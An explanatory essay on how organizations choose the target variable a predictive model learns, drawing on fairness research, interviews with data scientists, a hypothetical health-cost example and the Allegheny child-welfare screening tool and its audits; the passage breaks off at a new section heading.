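# Who chooses what a predictive model predicts, and how regulators review that choice

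## What a target variable is and why accuracy cannot test it

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, for estimating something an organization does not yet know about a new case. Hospitals and insurers use such models to pick patients for extra care, lenders use them to price or refuse loans, and employers use them to sort job applications. Developers usually build these models by supervised learning, which requires a file of past cases with recorded outcomes. The developer marks one column of the file as the *target variable*, the outcome that the model learns to predict, and software searches the other columns for patterns that go with it. The target variable's value for a single case, such as $6,200 for one patient, is that case's *label*.

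An organization's goals rarely settle which variable a model should predict, so someone has to choose it. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe this choice as a translation, in which practitioners turn a broad aim into a question about the value of some variable. An employer may want personable salespeople but have no record of who is personable. It does have sales figures, which are easier to monitor. If the employer uses them instead, a "good" applicant means one with high predicted sales, and every later test of the model will check how well it predicts sales.

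### Constructs and the records that stand in for them

Social scientists have long had terms for this substitution. A *construct* is the quality the organization wants to know, which people often cannot record directly. A *proxy* is a recorded outcome used in its place. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary into the study of algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They treat validity as a matter of degree that people must argue for with evidence, and they distinguish it from the usual test in computer science, which is how well a model predicts cases it has not seen.

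In medicine, the construct may be a patient's need for care and the proxy may be the next year's medical spending. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but spending also reflects access to care. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two patients with the same needs but different access will have different bills.

In credit, the construct is creditworthiness, roughly the ability and willingness to repay. A common proxy is whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within some period, such as 24 months. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that default is a less clear-cut target than it first appears. A borrower who was 89 days late gets the label "good". A borrower who lost a job, fell 95 days behind and then repaid everything gets the same "bad" label as one who never paid.

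For an employer, the construct is job performance and the proxy is often a supervisor's rating. That rating depends on both the employee's work and the supervisor's opinion of the employee. If supervisors have marked down disabled workers who did the job as well as their colleagues, the software cannot detect it, because it treats the ratings as correct.

Errors in a proxy matter most when they differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. Each reading from a ruler equals the person's true height plus a small error, and if the ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, and collecting more profiles will not remove that difference.

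A label can be written as *y* = *c* + *b* + *e*, where *c* is the construct, *b* is the average error for the person's group and *e* is random noise. If *b* differs between groups, the target has *label bias*. A model trained on *y* will learn *b* along with *c* wherever its inputs carry information about group membership. Random noise in labels can also bias a model, as in work by Gruber and colleagues cited in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026).

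### Three professional names for one object

Medicine, employment testing and credit each had a different name for the target variable before machine learning, which makes it easy to miss that they share the same problem.

Medical-device specialists call the best available evidence of a patient's true condition the *reference standard*. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a textbook chapter for regulatory professionals, uses "reference standard" and "ground truth" for the same thing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on diagnostic tests refers to comparing a new device with a recognized reference method or "gold standard".

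In employment testing, the target variable is called the *criterion measure*, the measure of job performance against which an employer validates a selection test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies jointly adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. Under these guidelines, an employer can defend a test with data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance. Somebody has to choose those elements and decide how to score them. In the 2003 edition of the guidelines' technical standards, the EEOC tells employers to consider possible bias in both selecting and using criterion measures.

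Lenders use a *default definition*, the rule that sorts past loans into good and bad. The law review article *Big Data and Discrimination* describes the next step, in which an algorithm takes in a file of past defaults and returns a formula that links a consumer's characteristics, such as income and credit score, to a probability of default. Changing the definition from 90 days past due to 60 changes some of the labels in the file and may change the formula.

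These terms are close but not exact equivalents. Strictly, a "reference standard" or "criterion measure" is what a test is judged against, while a target variable is what a model learns to predict. In machine learning the same recorded variable usually serves as both, because developers train a model on part of a dataset and test it on the rest. "Definition" makes it fairly clear that someone chose what to count, while "ground truth" suggests a fact about the patient, even when the record doesn't establish one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose file carries a negative label for a disease only because nobody tested for it.

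### Barocas and Selbst's argument

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst made the best-known statement that choosing a target is a judgment and that discrimination can enter through it, in a 2016 *California Law Review* article. They described five ways a data-driven decision can discriminate without anyone intending it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, lists them: how developers define the target variable and its categories, how they label the training examples, how they collect those examples, which input features they select, and "proxies", which in this list means inputs that happen to reveal membership in a protected group.

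Software can only look for something specific and measurable. "Good employee" is neither, so somebody must replace the phrase with a definition. This is uncontroversial for some tasks, such as spam filtering, where people roughly agree about which emails are spam, but not for hiring. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that there are usually many ways to define "good", that reasonable people will disagree about them, and that each can weigh more or less heavily on protected groups. The effect is sometimes obvious in advance, but often it is not. They concluded that designers have to predict the effect at the outset to avoid it.

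Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates the point with punctuality. Suppose a company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people in its city seldom live in the center, so they travel further to work and face more traffic jams and late trains. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further out, the company's choice puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in every other respect. This can happen even if the time clock records lateness exactly and the supervisors are entirely fair.

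Passi and Barocas distinguish this situation, in which a group does worse on the chosen quality itself, such as punctuality, from two others. In one, the record of the quality is less accurate for some groups, as when a developer uses arrests to stand for crimes and the police have arrested some groups more readily than others. In the other, the outcome is harder to predict for one group from the available data. Comparing error rates by group can reveal this difference in predictability. It will generally miss the bias in arrest records, because the records used for testing come from the same police, and it cannot show whether punctuality was a sensible quality to choose.

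An employer might well have good reason to choose punctuality as a target. A bus company needs drivers who arrive on time, while punctuality probably matters less to a software firm. Passi and Barocas accept that a target can affect groups unequally and still be rational and defensible. They object to avoidable harm, where another target would have served the business at least as well with a smaller disparity.

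US law has a similar structure. Under the theory of *disparate impact*, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if no one intended to discriminate. In an employment case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect. The employer then defends the practice as job related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can reply by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

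Barocas and Selbst observe that a court assessing the employer's defense would first consider whether the trait the employer seeks is related to the job, however the employer looks for it, and then whether the model predicts that trait. Choosing the target carelessly could therefore create liability by itself. In practice, they expected the doctrine to work better for inaccurate models than for accurate ones. When a model correctly predicts a legitimate trait that society distributes unequally, the dispute is over whether the trait matters enough to the job.

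Federal agencies have meanwhile been abandoning disparate impact theory. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims, in line with other agencies. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines for review. The "job related" test that Barocas and Selbst discuss is in the text of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, which an agency cannot repeal.

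### A perfect model that admits the wrong patients

An invented example illustrates the limits of accuracy. A health system offers extra care to patients with complex illness, admitting anyone whose predicted medical cost for the coming year is at least $8,000. Its patients fall into two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. The number of chronic conditions per patient has the same distribution in both groups, so their need is equal. They differ only in spending. The system spends $2,000 per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,400 on those in group B, perhaps because people in group B live further from clinics or have worse insurance. The model predicts each patient's cost without error.

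| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Cost per person, group A | Cost per person, group B | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 800 | up to $6,000 | up to $4,200 | nobody |
| 4 | 100 | $8,000 | $5,600 | group A only |
| 5 | 60 | $10,000 | $7,000 | group A only |
| 6 | 30 | $12,000 | $8,400 | both groups |
| 7 | 10 | $14,000 | $9,800 | both groups |

Patients in group A qualify for the program with four conditions, but patients in group B need six, because a group B patient with five costs only $7,000. The program takes 200 people from group A and 40 from group B.

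Now suppose a reviewer runs the standard checks.

- **Accuracy.** The average gap between predicted and actual cost is zero dollars in each group.
- **Calibration.** A model is calibrated if, among people who receive a given prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. Everyone with a predicted cost of $8,400 goes on to cost $8,400, so the model is calibrated to cost in both groups.
- **Error rates by group.** In group A, 200 people really do cost $8,000 or more, and the model flags those 200 and nobody else. In group B, 40 people do, and the model flags exactly those 40. False positives and false negatives are zero in both groups.

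The result is very different when the reviewer measures need by counting conditions. Patients in group A get in at four conditions, so suppose that anyone with at least four deserves a place. Each group has 200 such patients. The program misses none of them in group A and 160 of them in group B, a false negative rate of 80%.

If a patient has *c* conditions and the system spends *p* dollars on each, the cost is *pc*, and the program admits the patient when *c* is at least 8,000/*p*. That threshold is 4 conditions for group A and 6 for group B (about 5.7, rounded up). Because *p* is lower for group B, any given predicted cost corresponds to about 43% more conditions in that group. For example, a prediction of $14,000 corresponds to seven conditions in group A and ten in group B. All of the reviewer's checks compared the model's prediction with *pc*, and none involved *c* alone.

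A better algorithm cannot help because there is no error left to remove. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* makes the general point that additional data only makes a model better at predicting a flawed target. It also warns that fairness criteria involving the target variable, such as equal error rates and calibration, become "either meaningless or downright misleading" when the target is the source of the discrimination.

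*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes an employer in the same position. The company trains a model to predict performance review scores from résumés, then checks it against standard fairness metrics on data it had set aside. Those records contain the same kind of review scores, with whatever bias the reviewers had, so the model can pass while reproducing that bias.

Comparing admission rates, which doesn't require the target, would have alerted the reviewer. The program admits 20% of group A and 4% of group B, and a disparate impact case starts from a gap like this. But the gap alone doesn't prove that the target is at fault, since the health system can truthfully reply that patients in group B cost less. The example assumes that both groups have equal need. Real groups often differ in health, so a gap in admissions might reflect need, the choice of target, or both. To distinguish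 these explanations, the reviewer needs a second record that tracks need more closely than cost does.

With such a record, the program could also rank patients by their number of conditions. The same 240 places would then go to all 200 people with five or more conditions, 100 from each group, and to 40 of the 200 people with four. But the number of recorded conditions is also a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor receives fewer diagnoses, so the count could understate need in group B too, though perhaps by less than spending does.

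The numbers are invented, but Obermeyer and colleagues documented the same mechanism in a 2019 study of a health-risk algorithm that was in use.

### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of a predictive model can ask whether the model predicts its target well, whether the target is the right one, and who chose it. Answering each question requires different evidence.

Evaluators test how well a model predicts by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, overall and by group. Someone with the data can do this without knowing what the organization uses the model for. Most fairness evaluation consists of such comparisons too. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) calls this kind of evaluation essential but notes that it does not directly address whether an algorithm predicts its intended construct.

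The right target depends on the program's purpose. If the health system set up the program to hold down spending, cost is close to the right target and the admissions in the table are correct, but if the program is for the sickest patients, those admissions are badly wrong. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this "target-construct mismatch" among the recurring shortcomings of systems that make decisions from predictions. Researchers have proposed several ways to test for it, all of which need information beyond the target itself.

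A target can also be objectionable because of its purpose, even when it matches that purpose exactly. Passi and Barocas discuss universities that predict how large a discount would induce each applicant to enroll. In the calculation they quote, a university splits a $20,000 scholarship, which would have covered one needy student, among four wealthier students who each pay the rest of their tuition. The university gains $240,000 over four years. The objection is to the university's goal, which enrollment may measure very well.

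Adebamowo and colleagues base their proposal for ethical review on this distinction, using "target" for the construct or outcome that a study claims to predict, not for the recorded variable. They argue that construct validity establishes whether a measure captures a construct, and that reviewers should also ask whether that construct is the ethically appropriate one. They say a conventional validity evaluation would have approved medical cost as a target. Jacobs and Wallach used the same concept of construct validity but found that cost fell short in several ways. The two papers seem to differ mainly in which construct the evaluator starts from. Cost is a good measure of how much care people use but a poor measure of how much they need, so the result depends on whether the specification names use or need.

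It is therefore important to know who chose the target variable, but performance figures don't show this. A reviewer would have to read project documents and contracts and ask the people involved. The organization that uses a model may not have made the choice. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many of the important choices may already have been made when an organization deploys a system, and that their effects may become apparent only in use. A hospital that bought the hypothetical model could receive a "risk score" with flawless validation results and never learn that the vendor had defined risk in dollars.

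## Who settles the target inside organizations, from interviews and fieldwork

Researchers have rarely watched an organization choose a target variable. Passi and Barocas probably give the most detailed account. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, filled more than 400 pages with field notes, and conducted over 50 interviews with data scientists, product managers, analysts and executives. They report a case from a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have bad credit or little credit history. CarCorp sells these details to car dealers as "leads".

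### From a good lead to a credit score above 500

CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But the business team agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and then narrowed "quality" to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers have different approval rules, so the first target was a particular dealer's decision about a particular lead. The model would match people to the dealers most likely to approve them.

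The data scientists blocked this version. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and the rest had little incentive to start. The data scientists advised the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a target in the data they already had.

Business analysts knew that credit scores mattered a lot to dealers, and the business team asked whether a model could predict those instead. The Fair Credit Reporting Act barred CarCorp from obtaining a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that does not lend. CarCorp did have score ranges for about 10% of its leads, from affiliates and other agencies, but the ranges overlapped. For example, one affiliate might use 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500.

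While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the analysts came up with a shortcut. According to market research and industry word of mouth, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the model only needed to sort people into two classes, above 500 and below.

This made the task easier, but many leads fell between 476 and 525, close to the cutoff on either side, and the data scientist's best models predicted which side they were on only slightly better than a coin flip. He tried free tax data by zip code, which did not help. Experian, a credit bureau, sold richer data, but he could not tell before buying it whether it would improve the model, and the team decided not to buy it. Two months later the company halted the project.

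No single person chose CarCorp's target. The business side proposed each version, and the data scientists could veto one by reporting that the data would not support it. The final target, a score above 500, was the last in what Passi and Barocas call a chain of proxies. The score stood for a dealer's decision, which stood for whether the person could get financing, which stood for the quality of the lead. The records CarCorp held or could afford determined each proxy.

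The choice would have mattered to borrowers. Under the matching version, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. With the cutoff, people scoring below 500 might never reach one, even if some dealers had financed people like them before. But a model trained on dealers' decisions would have learned any prejudices in those decisions, and a cutoff might have sent dealers some people they would usually have overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not say which version was fairer, but they report that nobody on the project explicitly debated the ethics of the choice.

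This was a single project that never went into use. Passi and Barocas write that they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the company, but do not describe them. CarCorp is also not a lender, so the case is only indirect evidence of how a bank's modelers would settle on a default definition.

### What data scientists trade against validity

Interviews cover more organizations than fieldwork, but in less depth. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, between September and December 2023. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with the materials at hand. The data scientists mostly started from data collected for another purpose, rather than defining a construct, designing a way to measure it and then collecting data, as in textbook measurement.

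Each interview lasted about an hour. In the first part, participants recalled a past project and explained how their team had picked the target. In the second, they worked on a hypothetical task. Those from healthcare had to predict which patients would have high "medical acuity", and those from education had to predict which students were "academically at-risk". The interviewers offered several recorded outcomes and asked which would make better or worse targets. They then showed how well a model could predict each outcome and asked again.

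Participants weighed five criteria. *Validity* was whether the target captured what they meant to measure, though few used the formal vocabulary of construct validity. *Predictive performance* was how closely a model's predictions matched the recorded outcomes. *Simplicity* meant that colleagues could understand the target and engineers could maintain the model. *Portability* meant that the same target would work at other sites, and *resource requirements* were the time, money and data needed.

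Participants often gave up some validity to satisfy the other four. One led a data science team at a company whose essay-scoring software was used in schools across the country. The team considered a model with several outcomes, which would have been more valid, but dropped it because the extra parts made the code unreliable. Another participant worked on an online math tutoring platform and lacked good test scores to check its models against. More testing would have taken time out of a crowded school year, so this participant found a workaround using existing data. A third, who worked with veterinary records, accepted coarse health information because it was available across clinics.

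Participants were much stricter about predictive performance. Several had hard cutoffs, and one would proceed with a project only if the model reached an AUROC of 0.7. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so a model at 0.7 ranks seven out of ten such pairs correctly.

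Guerdan and colleagues suggest that the cutoffs were rigid because performance is easy to express as one number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. Participants adjusted their standard of validity to the stakes and to whether they could compensate elsewhere, for instance by changing the user interface. This is sensible in a low-stakes project, but over several rounds of revision a team can lower its standard a little each time to gain accuracy or simplicity. The researchers call this standard erosion and found signs of it in several projects.

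A team that applies a fixed cutoff to predictive accuracy but a flexible standard to how well a target matches the goal will favor targets that are easy to predict. Suppose the invented health system described earlier could predict which patients have many chronic conditions, with an AUROC of 0.68, and which patients will be expensive, with an AUROC of 0.80. A team with a cutoff of 0.7 would discard the first target and keep the second, although the first is closer to need. The cutoff would then influence who gets care, even though nobody had decided that spending mattered more than illness.

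The participants thought about validity, often with some care. In the hypothetical task, one objected to using time in hospital as a measure of how sick a patient was, because someone might spend 12 hours in an emergency department for reasons unrelated to illness, such as crowding or a shortage of staff. Others compared the rate of a disease in their data with the rate they expected, or printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain the scores.

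The sample was small, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks. They required experience or graduate training in the field, so less experienced teams may do worse. Most of the evidence is participants' recollection, and people tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. The researchers interviewed only data scientists, and a clinician or product manager on the same project might have given a different account of who decided.

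### Five ways to rework a target

When a target failed one of the criteria, participants changed it. Guerdan and colleagues identify five strategies for doing this, each of which raises a different question for a reviewer.

*Piggybacking* means adopting a formulation that others have used. A participant working on university admissions proposed predicting whether a student's college grade point average (GPA) would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so in similar systems. Piggybacking saves time and allows comparison with earlier work, but the earlier team's reasons for its choice may not apply to the new project. The essay-scoring team had this problem when it adopted the field's standard measure of agreement between model and human scores. The model that did best on this measure almost never awarded the top mark, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get it. The team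 had borrowed a performance measure rather than a target, but a borrowed target can go wrong in the same way.

*Composing* combines several outcomes into one. A participant wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of college freshmen and reasoned that test scores reflect knowledge, while grades also reflect effort. The participant therefore used the measure *w* = *g* − *ĝ*, where *g* is a student's GPA and *ĝ* is the GPA that a regression model predicts from the student's test scores. A student with a predicted GPA of 3.4 and an actual GPA of 2.9 would score −0.5, a sign of poor work ethic.

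The participant later taught a freshman class and noticed that students with low scores on this measure were more willing to copy homework. The scores also matched who stayed in college and graduated. This is some evidence that the measure is valid, but *w* contains everything that affects grades apart from test scores, including illness, a night job or a strict school. A night job could also make a student more likely to drop out. People inside a company can also resist composite measures. Another participant built one for student "engagement", and engineers and product managers distrusted it when it showed that their new features had not helped. The participant went back to single outcomes that colleagues regarded as hard data.

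*Swapping* replaces one outcome with another. A participant who was modeling health complications from diabetes began with a cardiovascular outcome. It proved hard to predict, so the participant switched to a measure of kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers available as inputs. It was arguably too closely related, because the kidney markers among the inputs overlapped with the definition of the outcome, making it unclear whether the model had found anything new. The participant tolerated this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for clinical use.

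*Bridging* substitutes a readily available outcome for one that is harder to obtain, and checks it against the latter where both exist. The participant from the tutoring company wanted to know whether changes to the platform's text helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A colleague's work suggested that performance on an early lesson was a good proxy for reading ability. The team trained a model to predict test scores from students' activity in that lesson, confirmed that it did reasonably well where scores existed, and used it for everyone else. Bridging is the only one of the five strategies that includes a check against a better measure, but its success depends on the tested schools resembling the rest.

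*Refining* keeps the outcome but adjusts the rule for recording it. The participant with the veterinary records needed a definition of each animal disease, but vets could not supply one that software could apply. The participant drafted a rule, used the clinical notes with the vets to find animals it had misclassified, and then changed the rule, for example by adding a condition about white blood cell count. This took 20 to 30 rounds. They stopped when the rule covered the main features of the disease, accepting that about 10% of cases would be mislabeled. That error rate may be harmless if the errors are random, but much less so if they fall mainly on one breed or one kind of clinic.

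Refining resembles creating labels from scratch, which Muller and colleagues studied in 2021, also by interviewing fifteen data scientists. Guerdan and colleagues summarize the results. Some teams wrote all their labeling rules before anyone labeled a case, which Muller and colleagues called principled design. Others revised the rules as labeling went on (iterative design) or treated the whole exercise as open-ended (improvisational design). In all three, people have to agree on what the label means. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that people construct ground truth rather than discover it, adds that budgets and deadlines shape labels, sometimes by leading teams to use crowd-work platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

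One participant in the 2025 study worked on a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have celiac disease. An early version predicted test results accurately, but the participant then realized that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked sick, whereas the clinic would apply the model to everybody. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*, because they exist only for people whom someone chose to test, treat, hire or lend to. No strategy could fix the flaw, and the team dropped the project despite strong support from several stakeholders. According to Guerdan and colleagues, the participant recognized the problem partly because of a personal interest in biostatistics. Without that interest, the team might well have gone ahead with the model.

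### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a target, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has done so in unusual detail. State law requires an investigation when a report to the county's child-welfare hotline alleges abuse or severe neglect. Call screeners decide whether to investigate the other reports, which are mostly about neglect, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them. The county hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology to build the model that produces the score. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California.

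Allegheny County's hotline screening model was meant to estimate a child's risk of future harm if the county did nothing. The developers explained the difficulty in a 2017 report, which the county later reissued as part of its Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). No dataset could show this risk, because the county had investigated about half of the children in its records, and its own decisions had partly shaped what happened to them afterwards. The developers considered four outcomes that the county did record.

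| Outcome | Decision | Developers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators confirm abuse or neglect | Rejected | No meaningful definition for most reports |
| Maltreatment kills or critically injures the child | Rejected | Too few cases: 21 children with an earlier report in about five years |
| Someone reports the child again within two years, if the county did not investigate | In use 2016 to 2018 | A low chance suggests the county can spare the family an investigation |
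| The child enters foster care within two years, if the county did investigate | In use since 2016 | Removal shows that officials were seriously worried about the child's safety |

Of the four, deaths and critical injuries are the closest to the construct, and the developers called them objective, but they are also the rarest. As at CarCorp, a lack of data ruled out a target that the people involved thought was better. The first version of the tool therefore used two models, one for repeat reports and one for foster care, and showed screeners the highest score from either model for any child in the report.

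The developers removed the repeat-report model in late 2018. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explained in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that a high score might only mean that the parents were in a custody dispute, or that someone kept calling about the same issue. Black children were also most overrepresented at the reporting stage, so a model that predicted reports would tend to carry that imbalance forward. Call screeners had not found that the calls with high repeat-report scores were the ones that needed investigating, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that these scores added nothing to the foster-care scores. Front-line staff thus had some influence on the choice of target, but only after the tool had been in use for more than two years.

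#### Predicting harm or predicting the agency

Officials and a judge decide whether a child enters foster care, so a model trained on those decisions may learn how the child-welfare system responds to families, including any bias in its responses. The developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, called this a valid concern and tested for it with records from the hospital that most children in the county use. If the score reflects real danger, children with high scores should have more injuries. They used cancer as a "placebo" because child abuse does not cause it.

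They reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report with the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 means the two odds are equal.

| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers concluded that the tool identifies children's risk of abuse-related injuries only, but the table supports this less firmly than they suggest. High scores go with more injuries in both groups, which is evidence that foster care reflects more than the agency's habits. However, among children who are not Black, the ratio for cancer (1.68) is as high as the ratio for abusive injury (1.60). Cancer is rare, so its estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), but even the lower end is above 1.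 The score may partly reflect poor health or frequent contact with hospitals.

The ratios are also lower for Black children in every row, so a high score is a weaker sign of injury for them. This would be expected if the system removed Black children on weaker grounds, but it could also have other causes, such as differences in which injuries lead to a hospital visit. The tool's AUROC of 0.76 would have passed the 0.7 cutoff described above, and it was similar for Black children (0.74) and others (0.77). These figures measure how well the tool predicts foster care, so they cannot show whether the score tracks harm.

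The second version also has a problem similar to the celiac one. The developers trained and tested it on only 45,801 of the 82,211 records, those of children whom the county had investigated, but the county uses it to score incoming reports before anyone has decided whether to investigate. The developers knew that past screening decisions had shaped their data, and they judged the model useful anyway.

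#### The 2023 audit and the replies

In 2023 researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, published an audit based on data and model weights from the county. In *The Devil is in the Details*, they argue that the developers' design choices amounted to policy decisions made without democratic oversight.

The auditors objected mainly to choices other than the target. The tool gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child, and under the county's rules this would have labeled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. It uses juvenile probation and public mental-health records, in which some groups appear more often. It also counts whether a parent has ever been in the county jail, which the parent can never change. When the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation data, the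 AUROC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could have left those records out with almost no loss of accuracy.

The ACLU researchers commented only briefly on the target. They asked how anyone could measure the tool's errors when it both predicts and influences the agency's future actions, which creates a feedback loop, but said they were not trying to answer the question. Although they were critical of the tool and had access to the model's weights, they spent most of their effort on the inputs and how the county presented the scores.

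A lawyer who works with Colorado's office for parents' counsel also objected to the target. She told the ABA Journal, in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, that such a tool is "processing its own process" because it predicts how likely a biased system is to remove a child.

The auditors twice asked the county for comment before publishing and received none. A county spokesman also declined to answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about the criticism. The AP's 2023 story, *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, revealed that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled people. The county did defend its use of disability-related data, saying it can be "predictive of the outcomes". Putnam-Hornstein told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child-welfare risk assessment, on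 paper or by computer, that ignored parents' mental health and substance use. She also said the score was only advisory.

The county's argument depends on the target being right. If officials have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal because of that mistake. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that disabled people are overrepresented in the system but that there is no evidence they harm their children more often. The county's argument would be stronger if disability also predicted an outcome that the agency does not control, such as injuries.

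In April 2024, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defended the tool at greater length in a review of research on it. The department partly addressed the feedback loop by stating that neither the investigator nor any caseworker sees the score once a case is open for investigation. A lawyer for one family gave the ABA Journal a different account, saying a caseworker told the parents that "the machine" had labeled them high-risk. Even if the county always follows its rule, the score still affects which families are investigated, and removals usually happen after an investigation.

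The review's central claim is that the tool reduced racial disparities. It relies heavily on *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which compares the gap between Black and white children before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports that the tool did not affect as a baseline. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Among investigated children, the gap in removals fell from 4.3 to 1.2 points. Two of the paper's three authors built the tool, but the county also cites an evaluation by Stanford researchers, which found changes in the same direction, and a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. In the trial, the racial gap in hospital stays for injuries shrank by 56%.

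The trial is the best of this evidence because it was randomized and the child-welfare agency does not decide who is hospitalized. All three studies compare screeners who have the tool with screeners who do not. They suggest that the tool made decisions more even-handed, which is a serious point in its favor. None of them compares foster care with another target, so they cannot show whether a different target would have done better.

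The county's own wording obscures the distinction between target and construct. In the 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the target: the score is the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. On its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department instead describes the construct, writing that the score "estimates the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". A parent who read only the web page would not learn that the model predicts a decision by officials.

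### Models that arrive with a target

Allegheny County helped choose its target, but agencies that adopted later versions of the tool started with an existing one. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in Colorado with a tool from Vaithianathan's center in Auckland. Like the earlier tools in Allegheny County and in Douglas County, Colorado, this tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years of a report. Such piggybacking, in which a supplier reuses a target from its earlier tools, can be reasonable because the agencies do similar work and the developers have studied this target for years. But agencies differ in how readily they remove children, so the same target can mean something different in another county.

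The Auckland center also built a tool for Allegheny County's housing services. According to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024), the tool combines three models, each of which predicts one outcome in the 12 months after a person's assessment: a jail stay, a Medicaid-funded hospital stay for mental health or addiction, or at least four Medicaid-funded emergency visits. The county already had records of all three in its data warehouse. A person who spent the whole year on the street but never went to jail or a hospital would count as having had no adverse event.

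Officials who use a supplier's model may know little about what is in it. A spokeswoman for Larimer County told the Associated Press that the county did not know which variables its tool used or how it weighted them, because the Auckland team had written the code. The head of child welfare in Los Angeles County could not explain how his agency's tool worked and said it was beyond his staff's expertise. He and officials at two other agencies referred detailed questions to the developers. The developers, academics who publish their methods, pointed out that they had released descriptions of the data fields for every model in full use. Buyers of commercial software may have no such documents.

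The suppliers in the two earlier studies made choices that their customers would have had trouble seeing. If CarCorp's last version had worked, dealers would have received only leads with predicted scores above 500 and might never have known that other people had applied. Schools that bought the essay-scoring software got a model with a single outcome, which its makers had chosen largely because it was easier to maintain. Little comparable evidence exists about companies that sell hiring or lending models. Neither Passi and Barocas nor Guerdan and colleagues studied a lender or a hiring vendor, and Guerdan and colleagues caution that data scientists in finance, who work under different regulations, may apply other criteria.

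## What changes when the target changes, from re-analyses of deployed systems

Customers who see only a risk score cannot easily tell what its target leaves out, but researchers can if they have the scores a working system gave to real people and data on what happened to those people afterwards. They check whether people with equal scores had similar results on another outcome that should be closer to the construct. If they also have the model's inputs, they can train new models on a different target and see whom those models would have selected.

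The retraining works like an experiment. Researchers train two models on the same people and the same inputs and change only the target, so any difference in which patients the models select must come from the target or from chance. A buyer who compares two vendors' products cannot isolate the effect of the target, because the products may also differ in their data or software.

Few outsiders get enough access to re-analyze a deployed system, because companies usually keep widely used models confidential. The published cases come from organizations that opened their records, which may not be typical. These cases are good evidence that a poorly chosen target can do harm, but they don't show how common the problem is.

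### A health score that predicts spending

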